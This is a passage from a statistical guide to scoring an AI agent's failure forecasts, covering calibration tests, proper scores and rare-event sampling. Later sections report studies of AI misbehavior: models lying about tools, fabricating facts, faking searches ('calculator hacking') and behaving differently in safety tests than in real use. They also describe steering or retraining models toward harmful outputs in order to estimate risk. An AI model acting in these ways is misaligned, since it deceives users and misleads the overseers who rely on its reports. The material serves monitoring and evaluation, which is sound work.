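*Metrics of calibration for probabilistic predictions* (Arrieta-Ibarra, Gujral and colleagues, 2022) recommends this plot because miscalibration appears as a slope, which between any two points equals the average gap between observed frequency and forecast. A calibrated agent's plot stays close to zero. Before dividing by $N$, the six-forecast agent's running total is 8 after the 0.05% forecasts, then 12, 11, 31, 51 and 60. It rises by 20 over the 800 changes with a 2% forecast, a slope of 2.5 percentage points.

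Two numbers summarize the plot: its greatest distance from zero, and its range. The range is the highest point minus the lowest, which equals the largest total error over any unbroken stretch of forecasts. For the agent that gives risky changes a 0.1% chance of failure and safe ones 1.9%, the running total climbs to 90 and then falls back to zero. Divided by the 10,000 forecasts, both numbers are 0.009, although the observed-to-expected ratio is exactly 1.

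Noise pushes these numbers above zero even for a perfectly calibrated agent, but the evaluator can't make this worse by choosing too many bins. With $k$ expected failures, a calibrated agent's greatest distance from zero averages about $1.25/\sqrt{k}$ times the base rate. That is 12.5% of the base rate with 100 expected failures and 40% with ten.

The method is weakest at detecting errors in forecasts for the safest changes. The extreme agent's running total rises to 18 and returns to zero, so its greatest distance is 0.0018, only about one and a half times what noise alone would produce. Yet if the agent's forecasts were right, the chance of 20 failures in a group where it forecast 2 would be less than one in a trillion. Because the plot measures errors in numbers of failures, noise from the riskier changes can hide a tenfold error among the safe ones. The company should therefore also calculate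 a separate observed-to-expected ratio for the lowest forecasts.

### Testing a fixed set of outcomes

The traditional calibration test, the Hosmer–Lemeshow test, usually divides the forecasts into ten groups of equal size and adds up the squared gaps between observed and expected failures, each divided by its variance. Van Calster and colleagues call it outdated. The result depends on the grouping and doesn't show whether the forecasts were too high or too low. The test is also less reliable when failures are rare. For example, a group of 1,000 changes with forecasts of 0.05% has 0.5 expected failures. If the forecasts are right, there is still a 1.4% chance that three or more changes fail, which would add at least about 12.5 to the total. The test rejects calibration when the total for all ten groups exceeds 18.3.

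A likelihood-ratio test checks whether the recalibration line fits the outcomes significantly better than the original forecasts. It is the most powerful test when a straight line describes the errors, but it can miss errors of other shapes.

Sadatsafavi and Petkau (2023), in *Non-parametric inference on calibration of predicted risks*, propose a "bridge test" that uses the cumulative differences. They rescale the running total by its standard deviation for a calibrated agent, and measure progress along the plot by the share of variance accumulated so far:

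$$S_k = \frac{\sum_{i\le k}(y_i-p_i)}{\sqrt{T}}, \qquad t_k = \frac{\sum_{i\le k}p_i(1-p_i)}{T}, \qquad T=\sum_{i=1}^{N}p_i(1-p_i)$$

The final value $S_N$ tests whether the totals agree, and for a calibrated agent it roughly follows a standard normal distribution. The test then removes the overall trend and takes the largest remaining deviation, $B = \max_k|S_k - t_kS_N|$. When $B$ is large, its p-value is about $2e^{-2B^2}$. For a calibrated agent, $S_N$ and $B$ are independent in large samples, so the test can combine their p-values into one.

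Sadatsafavi and Petkau tried this test on a model that predicts death within 30 days of a heart attack. They deliberately built the model from only 500 patients and tested it on 23,034 others, of whom 6.8% died. The predicted and actual death totals agreed well (p = 0.49), but the second part of the test gave a p-value below 0.001. The model overstated the risk by 8.6 percentage points on average for patients with forecasts above 23%, and understated it by 0.4 points for everyone else.

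The bridge test gives the extreme agent a p-value of about 0.016. A simpler test by Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, which uses only the greatest distance from zero, gives 0.13, so the agent would pass.

These p-values rely on large-sample approximations. Sadatsafavi and Petkau suggest that $T$ should be at least 30, which at a base rate of 1% means about 30 expected failures. With fewer, the company can simulate outcomes from the forecasts and compare the real result with the simulated ones.

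Their simulations of the test's power used events that happened about half the time, so the results don't carry over to rare failures. For an agent that states 1% when the true risk is 2%, a test of the total needs about 800 changes, as calculated earlier. Testing the slope takes longer. With forecasts as widely spread as the six-forecast agent's, 100 failures give an 80% chance of detecting a slope of 0.8, but 25 failures give the same chance only for a slope below about 0.6. An agent that passes with only 25 failures may still be badly miscalibrated. Van Calster and colleagues warn that people wrongly use such results to claim good calibration.

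### Testing as outcomes arrive

The company will probably want to check its agent every week instead of waiting a year. Repeating an ordinary test every week would produce false alarms, just as testing many forecast levels does. Sequential tests avoid this by using e-values, which work like a bet against the agent.

Suppose the company starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that failures are twice as common as the agent forecasts. For a change with a 1% forecast, a failure multiplies the stake by 2%/1%, which is 2, and a success multiplies it by 98%/99%, which is about 0.99. If the forecast is right, the expected multiplier is

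$$0.01\times 2 + 0.99\times\frac{0.98}{0.99} = 1$$

so the company can't expect to profit. A result known as Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the stake will *ever* reach $1/\alpha$ to at most $\alpha$. The company can look as often as it likes and reject the agent's forecasts when the stake reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of rejecting a calibrated agent.

If the true risk is 2%, the stake reaches 20 after a little over 800 changes on average, about as many as the fixed test needs. The company can also check for overstated risk by splitting its stake between a bet on doubled risk and one on halved risk. The split is valid because averages of e-values are also e-values, as *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration* (2021) explains.

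A plot of the stake over time helps with monitoring. According to *Assessing the calibration of multivariate probabilistic forecasts* (2023), a rising line indicates a period of miscalibration. A falling line means either that the forecasts are calibrated or that the type of error has changed. If the stake starts to rise soon after the company replaces the agent's underlying model, the new model is a likely cause.

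With a 14-day horizon, the agent makes hundreds of other forecasts while the company waits for one outcome, and a shared cause such as a faulty test server could make several of those changes fail together. Multiplying the results as if they were independent would then exaggerate the evidence. *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts* (2026) shows that the simple product does not give a valid sequential test when outcomes arrive with a longer lag. One of its remedies changes the stopping rule. Another adjusts the running stake to restore the guarantee, but greatly reduces the test's power.

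### Comparing two forecasters

Calibration tests can't determine which of two agents is better, because an agent that predicts the base rate for every change will pass them all. Proper scores can, but the Brier score changes very little with errors in small probabilities. The table shows the expected scores of an agent that predicts 1% and another that predicts 0.1% when every change has a true risk of 1%. The last column gives the number of cases at which the expected difference between their scores reaches 1.96 standard errors.

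| Score | Agent says 1% | Agent says 0.1% | Increase | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier | 0.00990 | 0.00998 | 0.8% | 1,900 |
| Log | 0.0560 | 0.0701 | 25% | 1,000 |

The log score looks about thirty times more sensitive in percentage terms, but much of that difference disappears after accounting for noise. In practice, the log score needs about half as many cases. Even then, the company would have only about a 50% chance of seeing a significant difference.

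The Brier score ranks the agent that predicts 0.1% above the agent that predicts 1% whenever the observed failure rate is below 0.55%, halfway between the two forecasts. The log score does so only below 0.39%. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, calculated how often each score would favor the true forecast over a rival, given 10,000 cases, a true risk of 0.1% and a rival forecast of a third of that. The Brier score significantly favored the true forecast 21% of the time and the log score 30%. Nearly all the other comparisons had no clear winner.

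A forecast of 0% gets a better expected Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true risk. If the true risk is 1%, for example, an agent that forecasts 0% is expected to score better than one that forecasts 2.1%. The true probability still gets the best expected score, so *The problem with the Brier score* goes too far when it concludes from similar examples that the score can't be trusted to choose between forecasts. The Brier score ranks wrong forecasts by their absolute distance from the truth, while the log score gives much more weight to relative errors. Which is better depends on the decisions the forecasts will inform, and some proper scores count only the errors that affect those decisions. If those decisions are unknown, the log score is the better default for rare failures.

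Evaluators should also score rare failures separately from common events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes a set of 50 questions about events with a 50% base rate and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the rare events perfectly but knows only the base rate for the common ones gets an average Brier score of 0.125. A second forecaster knows only the base rate for the rare events but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the common ones. This forecaster averages about 0.10, which is a better score. Similarly, an agent that predicts both rare incidents and common test failures could get a good combined score even if it cannot foresee incidents at all.

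The company should compare agents on the same changes and calculate the difference in score for each change. For example, over a year, the agent that correctly sorts changes into a 4% group and a 0.25% group beats a constant 1% forecast by 0.0084 in log score. If the company treated the two scores as independent, the margin of error would be 0.012 and the comparison would be inconclusive. Using the difference for each change reduces the margin to 0.003. If the company wants to compare agents continuously, *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) gives a version of the betting method for two forecasters.

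An agent's score shouldn't depend on who else is competing. Earthquake researchers have used a "parimutuel gambling score", in which forecasters bet imaginary money against one another. Serafini and colleagues tested it on the same pair of forecasts as above, scoring each against a reference forecast that was five times too high. The score almost never significantly favored the true forecast, but in 33% of cases it favored the one that was three times too low.

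### A floor for the log score

One failure after a forecast of 0% makes the log score infinite. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) reports that forecasts of exactly 0% and 100% were not uncommon in its data from human forecasters, and that anyone using a log score would have to adjust those forecasts.

Under the logarithmic score, a failure after a forecast of 0% gets an infinite penalty, so evaluators usually set a floor on forecasts. With a floor of 0.01%, they score any lower forecast as 0.01% and any forecast above 99.99% as 99.99%. The penalty for a failure after a forecast of 0% is then 9.2, which adds 0.0009 to the average over 10,000 changes. The score is still proper, since an agent can't gain by misstating its belief, but all forecasts below the floor are now scored the same way.

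The company should choose the floor before it sees any outcomes. With a floor of $10^{-15}$, the penalty for the same failure would be 34.5, so someone who chose the floor afterwards could decide which agent won. A floor of 0.01% is reasonable for the company because it corresponds to one expected failure a year, and the data could hardly confirm a lower risk. The company should also report how many forecasts were below the floor and how many of those changes failed, because the floor makes it harder to see that an agent often predicts 0% and is sometimes wrong.

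### Skill scores and the parts of a score

A log score of 0.05 is hard to interpret without knowing the base rate. A skill score compares it with the score of a constant forecast of the base rate:

$$\text{Skill} = 1 - \frac{\text{agent's score}}{\text{base-rate score}}$$

A score of zero means the agent did no better than always predicting the base rate, a negative score means it did worse, and 1 is perfect. *Probabilistic forecasts of extreme heatwaves using convolutional neural networks* (2022) uses a log-score version for rare weather events and points out that even the best possible forecaster scores below 1 unless the available information fully determines the outcome.

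Skill at predicting rare failures therefore tends to look low. The agent that correctly sorts changes into 4% and 0.25% groups has a skill of 15% on the log score and only 2.3% on the Brier score, even though reviewing the 4% group, a fifth of all changes, would cover 80% of failures. The company can make the comparison more demanding by using the past failure rate for each kind of change instead of the overall base rate.

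An agent can have low skill because its numbers are wrong or because it can't tell risky changes from safe ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues separate the two by calculating the mean score three times: for the original forecasts, for the CORP-recalibrated forecasts and for the base rate. The three results give an exact split:

$$\text{Score} = \text{miscalibration} - \text{discrimination} + \text{uncertainty}$$

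Uncertainty is the score of the base-rate forecast. Discrimination is the amount by which the recalibrated forecasts beat it. Miscalibration is the amount that the agent loses by not being recalibrated. (The refinement part described earlier is uncertainty minus discrimination.) For the six-forecast agent, the split is:

| | Score | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
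| Brier | 0.00976 | 0.00011 | 0.00026 | 0.00990 |
| Log | 0.0517 | 0.0037 | 0.0080 | 0.0560 |

*Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (Gneiting and Resin, 2021) connects the split to skill, which equals discrimination minus miscalibration, all divided by uncertainty. On the log score, the agent's skill is 8%, and recalibration would raise it to about 14%. The log score also shows errors in small probabilities better here. Its miscalibration part measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence between observed frequencies and forecasts, as *Consistent and Asymptotically Unbiased Estimation of Proper Calibration Errors* (Popordanoska, Gruber and colleagues, 2023) explains. This divergence depends on the ratio between them, whereas the Brier score uses their squared difference.

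Rain forecasts for Niamey from the European weather centre's well-regarded ensemble system show why the split is useful. They had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 for always forecasting the base rate. Discrimination lowered their score by 0.044, but miscalibration raised it by 0.066. Someone who saw only the negative skill might have discarded the forecasts, but recalibration could have lowered their score to about 0.200.

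That figure is somewhat optimistic, because the recalibration used the same outcomes it was scored on. With few failures, the algorithm partly fits noise, which inflates the estimates of both miscalibration and discrimination. The company can estimate the size of this effect by running the algorithm on outcomes simulated from the agent's forecasts. It should also test any recalibrated forecasts on later changes before relying on them.

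### A minimum report

Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every evaluation of a medical model include the AUROC, a calibration plot, a measure of the model's usefulness for decisions, and a plot of the forecasts for cases with and without the event. They reject the common advice to replace the AUROC with the area under the precision-recall curve when events are rare, because that area depends on the base rate and so measures more than discrimination. They also advise against the F1 score, which combines the share of warnings that were right with the share of events found. Of their 32 measures, it was the only one that was not proper and also did not clearly measure either statistical performance or practical value.

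The table gives a minimum statistical report for the six-forecast agent, with 95% intervals in brackets. The numbers of failures needed, in the last column, are rough guidelines because they also depend on how widely the forecasts are spread.

| Item | Six-forecast agent | When to report it |
|---|---|---|
| Changes, failures and unknown outcomes | 10,000, 100 and 0 | Always |
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 2.5 (2.0 to 3.0) | Always |
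| Forecast and observed failures at each forecast level | As in the first table | Always |
| Floor, and number of forecasts below it | 0.01%, none | Always |
| AUROC | 0.81 (0.76 to 0.85) | From about 10 failures |
| Log score and skill | 0.0517, 8% (3% to 13%) | From about 10 failures |
| Brier score and skill | 0.00976, 1.4% (0.9% to 2.0%) | From about 10 failures |
| CORP diagram with a consistency band | All points above the diagonal | From about 30 failures |
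| Miscalibration and discrimination (log score) | 0.0037 and 0.0080 | From about 30 failures |
| Recalibration slope | 0.88 (0.73 to 1.03) | From about 50 failures |

With fewer than ten failures, the company can simply list each one next to the forecast that the agent gave for it.

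## Obtaining more failures to score against

A hundred incidents a year are enough to check the total number of failures the agent predicts, but too few to tell whether it is well calibrated at most of its forecast levels. The company can learn more by choosing carefully which changes to examine, counting milder failures, or provoking failures in tests where they do no harm. This extra evidence helps only if the company knows how it relates to ordinary use.

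### Sampling by forecast

Some failures don't show up as incidents. A change may silently corrupt records or open a security hole, and an engineer might need an hour to check whether it did. Suppose the company has time for 880 such audits a year. Of its 10,000 changes, 400 have forecasts above 5%, and 40 of those are faulty. The other 9,600 include 60 faulty ones. If engineers audit all 400 and a random 5% of the rest, they will find about 43 faults, compared with about 9 in a random sample of the same size.

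Each audited change from the lower group has to count as twenty, for the same reason that randomly released changes did earlier. The estimated total is the number of faults in the upper group plus twenty times the number in the lower group's sample. This estimate averages 40 + 20 × 3 = 100.

The estimate is right on average, but it can be far off in any one month. In a typical month, 3 of the changes above 5% are faulty, and so are 5 of the 800 below, for a true total of 8. The engineers audit 40 of the 800. In about three months out of four, those 40 include none of the five faulty changes, and the estimate is 3. If they include one, that change counts as 20 faults and the estimate is 23.

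The problem is even worse for the log score. A fault after a forecast of 10% adds 2.3 to the sum of penalties. A fault after a forecast of 0.1% adds 6.9, or 138 with a weight of 20, which is as much as 60 unweighted faults after forecasts of 10%. The company should therefore report how many failures each weighted score rests on and how much the largest single penalty contributes.

This design works very well for checking the high forecasts, because it finds 40 faults there instead of 3 or 4. It does not improve the estimate of the yearly total, which is 100 with a standard error of 34, compared with 32 for a purely random sample of 880. To estimate the total more precisely, the company should divide its audits roughly in proportion to each group's size multiplied by the square root of its failure rate. About 120 audits would then go to forecasts above 5% and 760 to those below, which lowers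 the standard error to 28.

Statisticians call this stratified sampling, and Williams and colleagues suggest it for misbehavior too rare to appear in their tests at OpenAI. It requires that changes are chosen for audit at random within each group, and that every change has some chance of being chosen. The auditors should not know the forecasts, because an engineer who expects a fault will probably look harder for one.

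### Sampling by outcome

Suppose the company wants to test a new agent on last year's 10,000 changes but cannot afford to run it on all of them. It can use the 100 changes that failed and a random 100 of the 9,900 that did not. This enriched sample contains no new failures, but it cuts the cost of collecting forecasts by 98%.

At every forecast level, the sample keeps all the failures and only one in 99 of the clean changes, so it multiplies the odds of failure by 99. If $\pi$ is the base rate in ordinary use and $\rho$ is the share of failures in the sample, the correction is

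$$\text{odds in use} = \text{odds in sample}\times\frac{\pi/(1-\pi)}{\rho/(1-\rho)}$$

A forecast of 50% that is calibrated in the sample has odds of 1. With $\pi = 1\%$ and $\rho = 50\%$, this corresponds to odds of 1/99 in use, which is a probability of 1%.

| Calibrated forecast in the half-failures sample | Equivalent in ordinary use |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11% |
| 50% | 1% |
| 90% | 8.3% |
| 99% | 50% |

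(The Meta model that learned from one failure in six changes needs the same correction, with $\rho$ at 17%.)

Without the correction, an enriched sample makes any sensible agent look far too optimistic. The six-forecast agent gave 200 changes a 4% chance of failure, and 17 failed. The sample contains all 17 failures but only about two of the 183 clean changes, so nearly 90% of the sampled changes with a 4% forecast failed. A 4% forecast in ordinary use is equivalent to 80% in this sample, so the fair comparison is between a forecast of 80% and a failure rate of nearly 90%.

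Alternatively, the company can leave the forecasts unchanged and count each clean change 99 times. The 4% group contains two clean changes, which gives an estimated failure rate of 8%. With only one, the estimate would be 15%. Taking 500 clean changes instead of 100 would put about nine in that group and make the estimate much steadier. AUROC needs no correction because it doesn't depend on the base rate.

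The company can't tell from this sample whether the agent's forecasts are too high or too low overall, because the company supplies the base rate itself. If the true base rate is 0.5% rather than 1%, every corrected risk is about twice as high as it should be. The method also assumes that the 100 failures are typical of all failures. A set that engineers assembled from memory would overrepresent dramatic outages. The new agent must not see the later repairs or any published account of the incidents. Nobody should tell it that half the changes failed, because it might then raise its forecasts by an amount the company couldn't know.

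### Near misses and milder failures

Most faults never become incidents. Suppose the company records 1,000 faults a year, and tests or staged rollouts catch 900 of these as near misses, before they do any harm. If the agent forecasts near misses as well as incidents, the company can measure the agent's observed-to-expected ratio to within about 6%, compared with about 20% using only the 100 incidents.

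To get from faults to incidents, the company has to multiply:

$$P(\text{incident}) = P(\text{fault})\times P(\text{incident}\mid\text{fault})$$

Overall, one fault in ten becomes an incident, but the rate may differ between types of change. Suppose user interface changes cause 800 faults and 8 incidents, while database changes cause 200 faults and 92 incidents. An agent that forecasts faults perfectly and divides by ten will predict 80 incidents from the interface changes and 20 from the database changes. The total is correct, but engineers who rely on the forecast will focus on the wrong changes.

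The ratio can also shift. If a better test suite turns half of the incidents into near misses, one fault in twenty becomes an incident. The agent's fault forecasts are as good as before, but incident forecasts derived from them are now twice as high as they should be. The company can use its hundred real incidents to check the ratio for each major kind of change, which takes far less data than checking every forecast level.

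For AI systems, it is unclear how well mild failures track serious ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had 15 models respond to 10,000 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chats from 2023 and 2024, and asked a judge model to flag misaligned behavior. For the 11 models that both methods covered, the ranking almost matched the one from Petri, an Anthropic tool that creates conversations designed to provoke high-stakes misbehavior (rank correlation 0.97). This could mean that ordinary failures predict dangerous ones or, as Sheahan and Carroll point out, that common, mild failures also drive Petri's overall scores. In the second case, the agreement would be little evidence about dangerous failures.

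Closely related failures can move in opposite directions. Williams and colleagues reported that, between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, responses in which the model lied about its tools rose from 65 to 207 per 100,000, while responses in which it asked for needless confirmation instead of doing the task fell from 45 to 18. Anyone who used one rate as a substitute for the other would have predicted a change in the wrong direction.

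### Replaying past work

A company can also rerun its agent on old tasks in a sandbox and count the failures. Running more tasks yields more failures, but the agent may behave differently in a test. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how OpenAI's agents handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real use, so the tests would have overstated the real failure rate.

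Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its success rate. Telling it the purpose of the test raised the rate substantially if the stated purpose was correct and lowered it if the stated purpose was wrong. Replaying real work avoids some of this problem because the agent gets an ordinary task rather than an artificial one whose purpose it might misread.

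### OpenAI's deployment simulation

The largest published check of this approach is the deployment simulation that Williams and colleagues described in June 2026. They took users' conversations with an earlier model, kept everything up to a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next response. An automated grader then checked each response for 20 kinds of misbehavior. Eleven concerned disallowed or harmful content, and most of the other nine concerned dishonesty or shirking, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. They used the share of responses showing each kind as its forecast rate.

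After release, they ran the same graders on real traffic, so any consistent grading error affected both sides of the comparison. In total, they analyzed about 1.3 million conversations.

The team first filed its GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the release. It then improved the simulation and filed new forecasts on April 20, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made its final forecasts after the release but without having seen the outcomes. Its forecasts for the three models before GPT-5.4 were retrospective.

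The team used the log score for its statistical tests, applying one forecast to every response in a category. It measured the size of errors with the multiplicative error, which is the larger rate divided by the smaller, using Jeffreys smoothing to keep the ratio finite. If the true rate is 10 per 100,000, forecasts of 5 and 20 are both off by a factor of two. The table shows six of the categories, in cases per 100,000 responses.

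| Category | Actual rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and actual rates on a logarithmic scale, across 60 pairs of a category and a release. The median error was a factor of 1.5. The correlation is less impressive than it looks because some categories are always a hundred times more common than others. For the 20 GPT-5.4 categories, the published rates give a correlation of 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2.

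The simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. Among disallowed-content categories whose real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, pooled over three releases, the simulation predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13 (54%). Three of the prompts' six misses were for extremism. Although the test was meant to provoke failures, no model had failed on any of the extremism prompts, so they could not show a change.

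The simulation had no overall advantage over assuming that nothing would change. It had the better log score in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The average depends almost entirely on the most common categories. The simulation did much worse on fabricated facts and better by nearly the same amount on lying about tools, while its gain on extremism was about 70 times smaller than either difference. The p-value was 0.20 before the team corrected a mistyped number, GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts.

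The simulation's worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate of 11.0 would have been a much closer forecast.

Sampling noise can't explain this. If the simulation used the roughly 200,000 GPT-5.2 conversations that the paper lists, a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 corresponds to about three cases, and the exact interval for three cases has an upper limit of 4.4 per 100,000.

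To find the cause, Williams and colleagues also used GPT-5.4 to replay its own conversations. Any difference between that replay and real traffic must come from the simulated environment, since the model and the conversations are the same. Comparing replays of GPT-5.2's and GPT-5.4's conversations with the same model isolates the effect of changes in what users ask. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The environment must therefore have distorted the calculator-hacking rate by a factor of at least eight. Replaying ten times as many conversations would have narrowed the interval around the estimate without correcting this error.

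The team suspects that the main cause was a difference, since fixed, between the software it used to generate the replayed responses and the software behind ChatGPT. Agents that use tools are harder to replay, because their actions depend on files, networks and services that have changed in the meantime. For about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, the team had another language model simulate the tools' responses. It then showed a judge model a real and a simulated session and asked which was real. At first the judge picked the simulated session only 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, when the simulating model also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

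OpenAI has since used such simulations to compare models. Its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misalignment as GPT-5.6 Sol over more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. A comparison like this is more reliable than a forecast of either model's rate, because an error in the environment that affects both models equally cancels out.

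Outsiders can run a weaker version with WildChat conversations instead of recent private ones, but this change increased the average error from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most relevant to agents than for the rest, so old chats are a poor basis for judging a coding agent.

### From category rates to single actions

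A deployment simulation makes one forecast per category and applies it to every response. Like the agent that gives every change a 1% chance of failure, it can be perfectly calibrated without identifying the dangerous cases. The forecasts also come from the people running the model, not the model itself. Good results therefore don't show whether an agent can recognize when its own action is dangerous.

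The rates are still useful for scoring individual forecasts. They supply the base rate for the odds correction and a benchmark for the agent to beat. If a reliable simulation gave 35 failures per 100,000 actions in a category and the agent's forecasts added up to only 2, the forecasts would be too low overall.

Replay can test a single forecast on its own if the company repeats the same task many times. Before starting, the agent states the probability that its work will cause a failure. The company then runs the task 1,000 times in a sandbox. Ten failures would put the true risk between about 0.5% and 1.8%, so a forecast of 0.1% would be too low for that task.

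But running one task many times tests whether the agent can predict what it will do, not whether it can judge a finished change. Once the agent has written the code, only the conditions around it, such as server load, can vary between runs. As with Gray Swan's repeated scenarios, a thousand runs of one task also provide little evidence about other tasks.

### Reaching rare failures in steps

If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, 3,000 runs will produce about three. Engineers who study rare breakdowns often split the problem into milder events that lead up to the serious one. Suppose a tenth of runs cause an error, a tenth of those errors reach users, and a tenth of those bring down the service. The probability is

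$$0.1\times 0.1\times 0.1 = 0.001$$

The company can run 1,000 simulations from the start, 1,000 from situations where an error has already occurred, and 1,000 from situations where the error has reached users. Each set yields about a hundred events. If the runs were independent, the final estimate would have a relative standard error of about 16%, against 58% for 3,000 ordinary runs. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) explains that the simulator has to store its complete state whenever a run reaches the next level, so that later runs can restart from there. Runs that restart from the same stored state resemble one another, so the real gain is smaller.

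In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to models that produce extremely long or repetitive responses. They searched near the prompts that had produced the longest responses so far, raised the length threshold and repeated the process. For some models, as few as 200 responses were enough for an estimate. Because they generated the prompts from random points in another model's vocabulary space, they caution that their probabilities do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in deployment.

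Splitting works when serious failures pass through recognizable stages. If an agent deletes a production database with one command, there are no intermediate stages to count.

The choice of method also depends on which errors matter. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares methods for estimating probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion in small language models. Some older methods that search for triggering inputs often found none and estimated the probability as zero. A splitting method often scored best when the scoring rule penalized over- and underestimates about equally, but a method that tended to overestimate could do best when the rule penalized underestimates much more.

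### Importance sampling

Another approach is to make the model itself more likely to fail, and then correct for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, created unsafe versions of five small open models by adding a vector to their internal activations that shifts them towards harmful answers. They sampled $k$ outputs from the unsafe version and estimated the original model's risk as

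$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here $h(x_i)$ is 1 if output $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $p$ and $q$ are the probabilities of that output under the original and the unsafe model. Suppose 200 of 500 outputs are harmful, and the original model is 4,000 times less likely than the unsafe model to produce each of them. The estimate is 200 × 0.00025 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary sampling from the original model would take about 10,000 outputs to find one harmful case.

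Angell and colleagues compared their estimates with the results of 10,000 ordinary samples for each of 313 harmful requests. They reached similar accuracy with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate risks of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. 10,000 samples are too few to check the lowest estimates, some of which are below one in a billion.

As in the audit sample, a few large weights can ruin the estimate. Suppose the original model can also fail in a way that the unsafe version rarely does. One such output with a weight of 0.05 would double the estimate in the example. If the sample contains none, the estimate is too low, and the sample gives no sign of the error. Long outputs make this worse because the ratio is a product over tokens, the word fragments that models generate one at a time. A difference of 1% per token grows to a factor of about 21,000 over 1,000 tokens. Angell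 and colleagues limited this problem by having the unsafe version write only the opening of each output and the original model write the rest.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, note that the steering method needs initial examples of the failure, which may be hard to find. They instead retrain a copy of the model towards the failure using a smoother signal, while monitoring the weights. For artificial events rarer than 1 in 10 million, such as the appearance of particular words, 128 outputs from a small model gave estimates within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repetitions. That accuracy would be poor for a 1% risk, but 128 ordinary samples would almost certainly contain none of these rarer events.

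Harmless outputs that the judge flags by mistake can outnumber the real failures, as wrongly attributed incidents can. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single responses, not on agents working through a task.

Their results suggest that a forecast made for one task may not hold for the next. They reworded each request 25 times without changing its meaning. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B rose from about 1 in 8 million to 28%.

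### Extrapolating from the riskiest cases

Since risk varies so much between requests, most of the danger in a large deployment may come from a few of them. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the riskiest requests in a small test to predict the riskiest in a much larger set. For each request they first estimate $p$, the probability that the model shows the behavior, and convert it to a score:

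$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p)$$

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of requests above a given score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores and extend it beyond them.

For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 tasks, 1% have a failure risk $p$ above 0.01% and 0.1% have a risk above 0.1%. From the first threshold to the second, $-\ln p$ falls by a quarter, from 9.2 to 6.9. If it falls by another quarter each time the number of tasks grows tenfold, the riskiest of 10,000 tasks should have a risk of about 0.6%, and the riskiest of 100,000 about 2%.

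Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous substances, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful answer. Their predictions of the highest risk were within a factor of ten 72% of the time. For misuse, 86% of predictions from 900 requests to 90,000 were that close. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of 50), so some misses were very large. About a third of the predictions were too low. Fitting a bell curve to all the scores did worse, with 72% of predictions too low, because it used typical requests to predict extreme ones.

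The result describes the worst case in a large set of tasks. The company can use it to judge whether 100,000 tasks are likely to include a very dangerous one, but not to identify that task or check whether the agent's forecast for it was right. The result also depends on future tasks coming from the same distribution as the test, so a line fitted before the company gives its agent access to the payment system may not hold afterwards.

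## Building the costs of missed failures and false alarms into a proper score

More failures make a score more precise, but the company still has to decide how much each kind of forecasting error should count. That depends on what its engineers do with the forecasts. Suppose a review costs $50 in engineer time and always catches any fault, while an incident costs $5,000.

### When a review is worth its cost

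If a change has a failure probability of $q$, merging it without review costs an average of $5{,}000q$ dollars. Reviewing it costs 50 dollars whatever happens. The review therefore pays when $5{,}000q > 50$, which means when $q$ is above 1%. If a review costs $C$ and an incident costs $L$, the decision threshold is

$$c = \frac{C}{L}$$

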